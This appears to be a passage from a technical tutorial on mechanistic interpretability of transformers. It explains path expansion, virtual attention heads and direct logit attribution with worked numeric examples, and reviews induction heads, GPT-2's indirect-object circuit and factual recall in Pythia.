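| First head only | $(2+4)/2 = 3$ |
| Second head only | $2 \times (2+4)/2 = 6$ |
| First head, then second head | $2 \times (2+3)/2 = 5$ |
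| Total | 18 |

Elhage and colleagues call a pair of heads in sequence a *virtual attention head*, because it has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. The researchers often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may already move that information. A virtual head could also attend to something more abstract, such as the subject of the previous clause.

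"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" speculates that virtual heads matter more in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, there are $\binom{L}{k} H^k$ paths through exactly $k$ heads, and $(H+1)^L$ paths altogether. An attention-only model with 32 layers of 32 heads, as in Llama-3.1 8B, would have about $4 \times 10^{48}$ paths, compared with 1,025 terms in its layer sum. These are too many paths to list, so any practical use requires grouping or selecting them.

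### How one head changes where another attends

A second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output in three ways. It can pass the output on through its value matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call *V-composition*. This produces the virtual heads. The output can also change the second head's keys (*K-composition*) or queries (*Q-composition*), and either change affects where the second head attends.

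Q- and K-composition have no terms in the path sum for the logits because they act through $A^{h_2}$, which is held fixed in the sum. In the two-position example, dropping the first head's two paths from the table leaves $4 + 6 = 10$. But if the second head's keys depended on the first head's output, removing the first head might make the second head attend only to the first position. The second head would then add $2 \times 2 = 4$, making the final value 8.

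The *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models, depends on K-composition. It continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", the name has appeared once, and the current token is a second "D". Two heads then work together to predict "urs":

1. Back at the first "urs", a first-layer head that attends to the previous token copies information about "D" into the stream. The stream at "urs" now also records which token came before it.
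2. At the second "D", the induction head in the second layer computes a query that matches keys containing "the previous token was D". The key at the first "urs" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

If no earlier copy of the current token exists, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does very little.

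In the path sum, the increase in the logit of "urs" appears almost entirely as a single-head term for the induction head. The previous-token head's terms cover only its own single-head path and its virtual heads, and they may be close to zero. Someone ranking heads by the size of their terms could easily discard the previous-token head as irrelevant, even though the induction head would not have attended to "urs" without it.

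To check their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow which are useless on such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with this, as the K-composition term favoured matching identical tokens and the OV matrices favoured copying.

Attention scores can be expanded in the same way as the logits. A second-layer score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where each stream is the embedding plus 12 first-layer head outputs. Multiplying out gives $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms for each second-layer head. One uses only the embeddings, 12 come from Q-composition alone, 12 from K-composition alone, and 144 from both. The induction head's token matching comes from one of the K-composition terms. The expansion is exact once the first-layer attention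 patterns are fixed, but the softmax is nonlinear, so a first-layer head's share of a score is not a share of the attention weight.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) applies this idea to GPT-2, a full language model with MLP layers. GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. The paper links two heads when the earlier one has a direct causal effect on the later one's attention score, and finds that these links are generally part of paths that affect GPT-2's performance on the task. Attribution graphs, a later method for tracing a logit back through the network, miss the influence of earlier heads on later attention scores if they too treat the attention patterns as fixed.

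### Measuring how much longer paths matter

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether the 144 virtual heads in their two-layer model could safely be ignored. Each might have a negligible effect while all of them together had a large one. No ordinary ablation can answer this, because virtual heads exist only in the expanded equation and there is nothing in the running model to set to zero. Their algorithm gets around the problem by reusing outputs from earlier runs:

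1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Compute and save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Compute and save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run in its place. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until the paths have reached their full length.

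In step 2 every head receives only the embeddings, so the loss comes from the direct path alone and the saved outputs are the single-head terms. Step 3 puts these outputs into the stream, so its loss comes from the direct path and all single heads. Each further run allows paths one head longer. In the two-position example, the successive runs end at 4, 13 and 18, so the single heads add 9 and the virtual head adds 5. An $L$-layer model needs only $L+1$ runs after the first, however many paths it has.

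In the two-layer model, the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues concluded that studies of such a model should focus on the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer. They stress that the result does not concern Q- or K-composition, because every run uses the original attention patterns. The second-layer heads may reduce the loss as much as they do because the first layer helps determine where they attend.

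The loss is also nonlinear in the logits, so the loss reduction credited to a set of paths can depend on the order in which paths are added. The reduction credited to virtual heads is the further drop in loss from adding them after all shorter paths.

Their original reason for ignoring virtual heads was a diagram of how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For V-composition, for example, they computed

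$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The published diagram showed only K-composition, and only with a single first-layer head.

That diagram was wrong. According to a later correction to the article, a software library reordered the matrices to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. The corrected diagram shows more composition between heads. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one. K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The bug affected only this diagram, according to the correction,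 so the loss measurements are still valid and are now the better evidence that virtual heads matter little in this model.

### What the small models leave out

The main limitation, which Elhage and colleagues call a major weakness, is that the analysis leaves out MLP layers. They estimate that these layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with MLP layers, so less than the remaining third of a model can be understood without them. An attention layer is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, but an MLP layer has no equivalent component that can be fixed to leave a linear function.

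The expansion still works on either side of an MLP layer's nonlinearity. In a one-layer transformer, a neuron's input before the nonlinearity is a linear function of the residual stream, so it divides into a direct path and one term per head, just as a logit does. After the nonlinearity, the neurons of the last MLP layer affect the logits through the fixed matrix $W_U W_{\text{out}}$. But the expansion can't extend a path through a neuron, so in a full transformer you have to keep each MLP layer's output as a separate term, as the layer sum does.

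Normalisation causes a smaller problem. One can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, so each normalisation multiplies the paths through it by an extra factor. For a given text these factors are known, and freezing them along with the attention patterns makes the sum exact again. But paths through different layers are multiplied by different factors, so Elhage and colleagues warn that it is hard to compare the importance of virtual heads built from different layers.

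The models are small even by the standards of 2021, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. They also add position vectors only when computing queries and keys, which is unusual and keeps these vectors out of the residual stream and the path sum. In a model that adds position vectors to the embeddings, as the original transformer does, those vectors would add their own paths to the sum.

Some of the findings carry over to large models. Elhage and colleagues report that these models form many induction heads, also built mainly by K-composition with a previous-token head. They also saw hints of "memory management", in which heads and neurons write the negative of what earlier ones wrote, so another term may cancel a large one.

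### Where the expansion came from

Elhage and colleagues credit earlier work for the algebra. They trace the residual stream to highway networks and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which carry a running memory along a sequence), and then to ResNets. They credit the paths to Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), whose *Attention is not all you need* had derived the same structure earlier that year. They see their own contribution as using this structure to reverse-engineer models.

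Dong and colleagues instead wanted to know what happens to a stack of attention layers without residual connections or MLP layers. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average, so repeated attention tends to make all the vectors alike. They proved that this happens very quickly when the weights are small enough. Ignoring constant factors, their bound on the difference between token vectors is cubed at every layer, so a bound of 0.5 shrinks to 0.125, then about 0.002, then less than 0.00000001.

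To prove this for many heads at once, they wrote the output as a sum over paths. In their notation $X$ has one row per token, and a path that goes through heads $h_1, \dots, h_L$ contributes

$$\big( P_{h_L}^L \cdots P_{h_1}^1 \big)\, X\, \big( W_{h_1}^1 \cdots W_{h_L}^L \big)$$

where the matrices $P$ are attention patterns and each $W$ combines a value and an output matrix. Residual connections add paths that skip layers, including one that skips all of them and so preserves the differences between tokens.

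Dong and colleagues also measured which paths were useful. They trained small attention networks with six layers and two or three heads per layer to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set. Then they kept only a random sample of paths of a given length and tested the network's accuracy. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Longer paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that the networks behave like ensembles of shallow ones.

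This conclusion is too strong for the same reason that the path sum understates the previous-token head's contribution. The short paths used attention patterns from the complete trained network, and its later patterns depend on what earlier heads wrote. The sampling may also have favoured short paths. Six layers of two heads give 12 paths through one head and 160 through three, so a sample of ten paths of each length would include most of the one-head paths but only a sixteenth of the three-head paths.

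Dong and colleagues cite Veit and colleagues for an "analogous interpretation" of residual networks as collections of paths. Elhage and colleagues do not mention Veit and colleagues in their discussion of earlier work. The documented connection between the unraveled view and the transformer path expansion therefore comes from Dong and colleagues. The ideas are similar, but there is no evidence that the 2021 expansion started from the 2016 one.

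The closest earlier work in interpretability was the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers to see how the prediction develops. Elhage and colleagues say they started from a similar observation but decided that the stream is not the fundamental object to study. Because the stream is a sum of the outputs of many heads and neurons, they multiply out the weights that connect each head and neuron to the logits, then extend the linear calculation as far back towards the input tokens as possible.

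## Computing each layer's contribution to a logit

The last part of that calculation, from a component's output to the logits, works in any pre-norm transformer, with or without MLP layers. Researchers call it *direct logit attribution* (DLA). To find a component's contribution to a logit, you pass its output through the final normalisation, dividing by the same number the model used in the actual run (the *frozen scale*), and then through the unembedding.

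### Choosing the position and the target

To find out why a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", you need the residual stream at "in", the last token of the prompt.

You also need to choose a target, the quantity to divide up, which must be a weighted sum of logits. Probabilities don't qualify because the softmax is nonlinear. The simplest target is the logit of one token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit of the model's top-ranked next token to find attention heads through which a user's instruction outweighs a conflicting one that should have priority. But a single logit also includes any amount a component adds equally to every token's logit.

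You can remove this shared part by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, which gives the *centred logit*. This equals the average of the logit differences between the token and every token in the vocabulary, including itself. The average weights all the alternatives equally, so the centred logit for "Paris" mostly compares it with tokens that are implausible after "is in".

A logit difference compares a token with one alternative, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) point out in *Summing Up The Facts* that this can hide part of what a model does. To complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a model must work out both that the next word is a name and which name it is. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures only the choice of name. For their study of how models recall facts, they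 used the centred logit, so a component that raises the logits of all country names still counts towards the right country.

The alternative token should therefore match the question. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is about why the model predicts one city over the other, while the difference between "Paris" and "the" is partly about why it predicts a city at all. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, the manual page for the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that this choice is "both important and difficult" and recommends also looking at a component's effect on all tokens.

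### Saving the outputs

Computing the contributions requires running the model once on the prompt and saving, at the chosen position, the embedding and the output of every attention and MLP layer, exactly as the model adds them to the stream. If the model adds position vectors to its embeddings, as GPT-2 does, the computation also requires saving the position vector.

You also need $s$, the number that the final normalisation divided by at that position. For LayerNorm, $s$ is the standard deviation, and for RMSNorm it is the root mean square, in both cases including the small constant that many implementations add.

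### From the final normalisation to a dot product

Let $c$ run over the saved vectors, so the final residual stream is $x = \sum_c c$. Write $\bar{c}$ for the average of the entries of $c$, and let $c - \bar{c}$ mean subtracting that average from every entry. With LayerNorm, the logit of token $t$ is

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \Big( \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s} + \beta \Big) + o_t$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the normalisation's gain and bias, $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, and $o_t$ is an output bias, which many models lack. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so $x - \bar{x} = \sum_c (c - \bar{c})$. Multiplying by $\gamma$, dividing by the fixed number $s$ and taking the dot product with $u_t$ are all linear, so they apply to each term separately:

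$$z_t = \sum_c \frac{u_t \cdot \big( \gamma \odot (c - \bar{c}) \big)}{s} + u_t \cdot \beta + o_t$$

Each term under the sum is one component's direct logit attribution. The last two terms depend on the token but not on the text, so they don't belong to any layer. The same formula gives a logit difference when $u_a - u_b$ replaces $u_t$ and $o_a - o_b$ replaces $o_t$. The last two terms usually don't cancel in the difference. For RMSNorm, $\bar{c}$ and $\beta$ are left out.

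Every step here is exact because $s$ is the value the model used. But every component also helped determine $s$, so removing one would generally change $s$ too.

The gain can be moved into the unembedding. Since $u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot v) = (\gamma \odot u_t) \cdot v$ for any vector $v$, you can replace the unembedding row and the output bias once and for all with

$$u'_t = \gamma \odot u_t, \qquad o'_t = u_t \cdot \beta + o_t$$

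and leave only centring and division in the normalisation. This is called *folding*, and it doesn't change the logits. Centring can move across the dot product too, because $u'_t \cdot (c - \bar{c}) = (u'_t - \bar{u}'_t) \cdot c$. A component's contribution is then its dot product with a single vector, $(u'_t - \bar{u}'_t)/s$, which is the same for all components at that position.

Zeng and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formula. Omitting the divisor $s$ changes the units of the contributions but not their signs or ratios on a given prompt, because $s$ is the same for all of them. Omitting the gain can change their signs and ratios.

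### An example with four numbers

Our example model has width 4, with an attention layer, an MLP layer and a second attention layer. It uses RMSNorm with a gain of one and has no biases. Its vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows $u_A = (1, 0, 0, 1)$, $u_B = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $u_C = (1, 0, -1, 1)$. We want to know why it gives A a higher logit than B, so the direction is $u_A - u_B = (1, -1, 0, 1)$.

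The final stream in this run is $(8, 4, 4, 2)$, so the scale is $s = \sqrt{(64 + 16 + 16 + 4)/4} = 5$.

| Component | Output | Dot product with $(1, -1, 0, 1)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(2, 0, 2, 0)$ | 2 | 0.4 |
| Attention 1 | $(4, 0, 0, 2)$ | 6 | 1.2 |
| MLP 1 | $(-1, 2, 1, 0)$ | −3 | −0.6 |
| Attention 2 | $(3, 2, 1, 0)$ | 1 | 0.2 |
| Final stream | $(8, 4, 4, 2)$ | 6 | 1.2 |

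The model computes the same logits, 2.0 for A and 0.8 for B, from its normalised final stream $(1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4)$.

Attention 2 has the second-largest output vector but the smallest contribution, because most of its output raises the logits of A and B together. The contributions of attention 1 and MLP 1 have opposite signs, but you can't see this if you count the two as one layer and report only their total of 0.6.

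The same saved vectors give different answers for other targets:

| Component | Logit of A | Centred logit of A | A minus B | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attention 1 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0 |
| MLP 1 | −0.2 | −0.13 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Attention 2 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Attention 1 makes the largest contribution to A's lead over B but none to A's lead over C, because it raises the logits of A and C equally. MLP 1 lowers A's logit relative to B's and raises it relative to C's. Reporting only that "attention 1 promotes A" would omit its equal effect on C.

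### Checking that the terms add up

Because the formula is exact, the terms must add up to the model's logit, and a mismatch means there is a mistake. Checking in two stages helps locate it. The first stage is to compare the sum of the saved vectors with the final residual stream before normalisation. If they differ, a component is missing or was saved at the wrong point. The second stage is to compare the sum of the contributions and constant terms with the logit. If only this comparison fails, the places to look are the normalisation, the unembedding and the constants. This comparison is more reliable on single logits than on the difference between two, because an error that affects both tokens equally cancels in the difference.

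Missing biases are a common reason why the contributions don't sum to the logit. If you forget $u_t \cdot \beta + o_t$, the gap for a given token is the same on every prompt, which makes it easy to recognise. A bias inside a layer is easier to overlook when you divide the layer further. For example, an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs plus an output bias. If you leave out that bias, the gap in the logit varies a little between prompts, because the bias is divided by a different $s$ each time.

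Another mistake is reading the stream at the wrong position, usually at the predicted token instead of the one before it. When prompts in a batch differ in length, the software may also pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens at the end, so their last position holds a dummy token.

Mistakes with the gain are more serious. Suppose the second entry of the gain in our example were 2 instead of 1. The correct contributions to A minus B would then be 0.4, 1.2, −1.0 and −0.2, with a total of 0.4. Leaving out the gain would still give the old numbers, which have the wrong sign for attention 2. Applying it twice would multiply the second entry by 4 and give a total of −1.2, wrongly putting B's logit above A's. This can happen when someone combines two tools that each apply the gain. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a package for reading predictions from intermediate layers, turns off folding in TransformerLens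 because Tuned Lens already applies the final normalisation.

Small gaps may be due to rounding. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common for language models, can represent only multiples of 1/16 between 8 and 16, so a logit of 14.03 becomes 14. Converting the saved vectors to 32 bits before adding them avoids further rounding, but can't restore digits already lost when the model ran.

Rounding can also change what the model computes. In Mixtral, a gate sends each token to a few of several alternative MLPs, and a tiny error can send it to a different one. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 relative to the original model in half-precision tests. One remedy it suggests is to skip folding and centring the weights, but you then have to include the gain in the contributions yourself.

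A correct total doesn't prove that every term is right. If you swap the labels of two layers, the sum is still correct.

### Averaging over prompts

A single prompt may be unusual, so researchers often average contributions over many prompts. They have to compute each prompt's contributions with that prompt's scale before averaging, because dividing the average output by the average scale gives a different result. The averaged contributions still add up to the average target.

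The target may have to change from prompt to prompt. Suppose "Mary" is the right answer in half the prompts and "John" in the other half, and a component always adds 2 to the logit of the right name. Its contribution to the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit is 2 in half the prompts and −2 in the other half, so the average is zero. Its contribution to the right name's logit minus the wrong name's is 2 in every prompt, so the average is 2.

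Even with a sensible target, a reader needs some measure of spread to distinguish a component that adds a little every time from one that adds a lot occasionally, because both can have the same average. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found an attention head that promotes "basketball" for basketball players but doesn't promote other sports for other athletes. Averaging over all athletes would make it look like a weak contributor to sports in general. Other heads promoted the names of many cities whenever the prompt asked for a capital, by similar amounts whatever the country. Chughtai and colleagues report small standard deviations for these heads, which is evidence that an average describes them well.

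Some of the spread comes from variation in the size of the final residual stream. Chughtai and colleagues note that this size differs slightly between prompts, so a component's contribution can change even when its output doesn't. They also kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten highest logits, so their averages describe how the model recalls facts when it more or less succeeds and may not apply when it fails.

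### Software

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, which Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain. It can load more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families. In version 3, the recommended way to load a model is TransformerBridge, which wraps the model's original code from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. The older loader, HookedTransformer, still works but is deprecated.

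The change matters for anyone reusing old analysis code. HookedTransformer folded and centred the weights by default. TransformerBridge keeps the raw weights, and TransformerLens users who need the processed ones now have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. The usual sequence is then:

1. Load the model with `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(...)` and call `enable_compatibility_mode()`.
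2. Run the prompt with `run_with_cache`, which returns the logits and the saved outputs.
3. Call `decompose_resid` on the saved outputs to get the embedding and one vector per attention and MLP layer, with labels.
4. Pass these vectors to `logit_attrs`, with the token of interest and, for a logit difference, the alternative.

The code of `logit_attrs`, printed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), shows why the first step matters. The function centres each vector if the model uses LayerNorm, divides by the saved scale and takes the dot product with the token's unembedding row, but it never multiplies by the gain. With raw weights, its results therefore contain the error from the example above, unless every entry of the gain is one. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* accordingly lists direct logit attribution among the uses that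 need processed weights.

The processing also subtracts the average row from the unembedding matrix, so the attributions for a single token are already those of the centred logit. It folds $\beta$ into the output bias, which `logit_attrs` doesn't add. To check the sum, you have to add that bias and compare the total with the logits of the processed model, not with those from Hugging Face.

The check is worth running on every new model because the class containing these functions was written for HookedTransformer, and TransformerLens still has a warning that the class won't work with other models.

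The library's own example mislabels the most important component. It runs an eight-layer model on "Why did the chicken cross the" and computes attributions for "road". This gives a grid of 70 numbers, for ten components (the embedding, the position vector and eight attention layers) at seven positions (a start marker and six words). The code finds the index of the largest number, looks it up in the list of ten labels, and prints the label of the fourth attention layer. But the index counts through the grid row by row, and the first row holds the embedding at all seven positions. The index is 5, counting from zero, so the largest number belongs to the embedding at "cross", where the model is predicting the word after "cross". The most important component for "road" can be found by comparing only the ten numbers at the last position.

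### What a contribution means

A contribution of 1.2 from attention 1 means that its output added 1.2 to the logit difference between A and B on this input, with the scale held at 5. The difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so exponentiating each contribution gives a factor in that ratio. The four factors are about 1.49, 3.32, 0.55 and 1.22. Their product is about 3.32, so the model gives A about 3.32 times the probability of B.

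Percentages are less helpful. Attention 1 accounts for 100% of the difference, but the embedding accounts for another 33%, attention 2 for 17% and MLP 1 for −50%. When large contributions cancel, a component's percentage can be in the thousands without being very informative about the component.

The result is an accounting identity for this input, and it doesn't imply that removing attention 1 would shrink A's lead by 1.2. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, omits normalisation and writes the logits as $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $a$ is one head's output and $R(a)$ is what the rest of the computation adds to the stream. Direct logit attribution measures only the first term, but the second also depends on $a$. If MLP 1 contributed its −0.6 only in response to attention 1's output, removing attention 1 would remove both contributions.

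## Splitting a layer into heads, source tokens and neurons

You can divide a layer's contribution further whenever the layer's output is a sum. Each component's contribution is its dot product with the vector $\hat{u} = (u'_t - \bar{u}'_t)/s$, which is the same for everything written at that position. (For a logit difference, $\hat{u}$ is the difference between the two tokens' vectors.) If a layer writes $p + q$, its contribution is $\hat{u} \cdot p + \hat{u} \cdot q$, where the first term is the contribution of $p$ and the second is that of $q$.

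### The three splits

**Heads.** An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs $h^1, \dots, h^H$ and, in some models, an output bias $b_O$. The layer therefore contributes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat{u} \cdot h^k + \hat{u} \cdot b_O$$

Splitting the attention layers into heads requires holding only the final scale $s$ fixed, as in any direct logit attribution. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the split turns 12 attention terms into 144, plus the biases.

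**Source positions.** A head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution is

$$\hat{u} \cdot h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, \big( \hat{u} \cdot W_{OV}\, n_j \big)$$

where $n_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer. The factor in brackets is what the head would contribute if it attended only to position $j$. Here you also hold the attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the normalised source vectors $n_j$ at their values from the run. If the head's value calculation has a bias $b_V$, it adds the constant vector $W_O b_V$ whatever the head attends to, because the weights sum to one.

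Chughtai and colleagues write this formula with a LayerNorm around each term, but they treat normalisation as just a scaling factor, which amounts to freezing the scale.

**Neurons.** An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' activations $a_k$, each multiplied by the neuron's column $w_k$ of the output matrix, plus a bias if the model has one. A neuron contributes

$$a_k \, (\hat{u} \cdot w_k)$$

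Here you hold the activations and $s$ fixed. The column is the same on every input, so you can list the tokens that a neuron promotes without running the model, but the list is valid only when the activation is positive. Activations are never negative with a ReLU, but they often are in a gated layer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction in gated models had negative activations, so the list for each of these would show tokens that it suppresses.

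Take the four-number example from the previous section, where attention 1 wrote $(4, 0, 0, 2)$ and contributed 1.2 to A's lead over B, and MLP 1 wrote $(-1, 2, 1, 0)$ and contributed −0.6. Suppose the attention layer has two heads and the MLP layer has two active neurons:

| Part | Output | Contribution to A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | $(5, -1, 0, 2)$ | 1.6 |
| Head 1, from position 1 | $0.8 \times (5, 2.5, 0, 0)$ | 0.4 |
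| Head 1, from position 2 | $0.2 \times (5, -15, 0, 10)$ | 1.2 |
| Head 2 | $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$ | −0.4 |
| Neuron 1 | $2 \times (0, 1, 0.5, 0)$ | −0.4 |
| Neuron 2 | $0.5 \times (-2, 0, 0, 0)$ | −0.2 |

One head's contribution counts against A, which you can't see from the layer's total of 1.2. Head 1 gives position 2 only a fifth of its attention, but three quarters of its contribution comes from that position, so you can't work out where a head's contribution comes from using its attention pattern alone.

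The splits into heads, source tokens and neurons are exact, but they don't explain why a head attended to particular tokens or why a neuron was active.

### The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher on 99.3% of them.

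A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's average probability was only 49%, however, because the model also gives some probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, which would make sense if the paper counts an answer as correct only when the right name is the most probable token.

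To find the heads that directly affect the logits, Wang and colleagues used a method they call *path patching*. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output at "to" with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, keeping every other head's output fixed. They measured the resulting change in the logit difference. This experiment differs from direct logit attribution because the replacement can also change the outputs of later MLP layers and the final normalisation.

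Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The researchers worked backwards from these to find the others in the table. In each head's name, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Heads | Name | Where they write | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers | "to" | Attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers | "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
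| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads | "to" | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | Signal that "John" has appeared before |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads | Second "John" | Send the same signal by another route |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads | "went" | Record that the previous token was "John" |

The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding. This is close to the source-position formula with the attention weight set to one. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head.

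With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the two negative name movers passed the same test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head, so they reliably lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it picks the wrong name. A layer's total can obscure the effect of such a head. Layer 10, for example, contains both a name mover and a negative name mover, whose contributions partly cancel.

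### Heads that matter without contributing directly

The four S-inhibition heads act through the queries of the name movers, so they do not stand out when you measure direct effects on the logits. Without the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attend more to "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences where the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

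They also separated two signals in these outputs, one that identifies the repeated name and one that gives its earlier position. Reversing only the name signal reduced the difference to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99. The model therefore relies more on the name's earlier position than on the name itself.

The duplicate-token and induction heads affect the logits even less directly. They write to the residual stream at the second "John", so their output is not a term in the final stream at "to", and its direct contribution to the prediction is exactly zero, however large the vector. Other heads must first move the information to "to", so finding the duplicate-token and induction heads requires tracing contributions back through earlier layers.

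A change to the prompt supports this account. If the model finds the answer by selecting the name that is not repeated, repeating "Mary" should make it less accurate. When Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. Adding a sentence about "John" instead raised the difference slightly, to 3.64.

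The full circuit has 26 heads, which preserved 87% of the logit difference when the researchers replaced every other head's output with an average. But the circuit is incomplete. A search found groups of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the whole model left gaps of up to 3.09 logits between the two. The circuit also includes only attention heads, although the model could not do the task when the researchers disabled every MLP layer after the first.

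In 2022 this was the largest end-to-end explanation of a natural behaviour in a language model that Wang and colleagues knew of. Its logit difference measures only the choice of name, as Chughtai and colleagues later objected. Removing the name movers made other heads take over. Wang and colleagues thought this might be specific to the task, but later researchers found similar compensation in factual recall.

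### Factual recall as a sum of separate contributions

In the indirect-object task, information passes through a chain of heads, but Chughtai and colleagues found that models recall facts largely by adding up several contributions, each of which may be insufficient on its own. They mostly studied Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", that cover ten kinds of fact. They call "The Colosseum" the *subject* and "is in the country of" the *relation*.

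For each head, they split the contribution to the right answer between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed on average more than ten times as much as the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called the rest mixed heads. They acknowledge that the threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads promote facts about the subject, whether or not they answer the prompt. For example, a subject head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many possible answers, such as the names of countries, without favouring the right one. The MLP layers at the last position do much the same. The right answer gets the highest logit because subject heads promote it as a fact about the subject, while relation heads and MLP layers promote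 it as an answer of the right kind.

Their toy example is a model that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the "yes" score if the number is even, another adds 1 to it if the number is divisible by 3, and the "no" score is always 1.5. Only multiples of 6 get a "yes" score of 2, which is higher than the "no" score. The two components together therefore test for divisibility by 6, although neither does so alone.

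Splitting by source matters most for mixed heads, which would otherwise look like heads that simply know the answer. These are the contributions of two such heads in Pythia-2.8B:

| Head | Subject | Token | From subject | From relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 22 | The Colosseum | Italy | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 |
| Layer 22, head 15 | Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
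| Layer 22, head 15 | Michael Jordan | games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |

0.27 is the total minus the relation's share. The small mismatches in the other rows may come from tokens before the subject, such as "Fact:". In the second head, the relation "plays the sport of" slightly favours "games" over "basketball", but the subject's contribution reverses the order.

The information a head reads from a source token may have originated at another token. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one head's contribution came from the relation's tokens, but the head still favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had already copied facts about the athlete onto the relation's tokens. When they stopped those tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. They warn that this makes source splits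 less reliable for long prompts, where a model has more places to store information.

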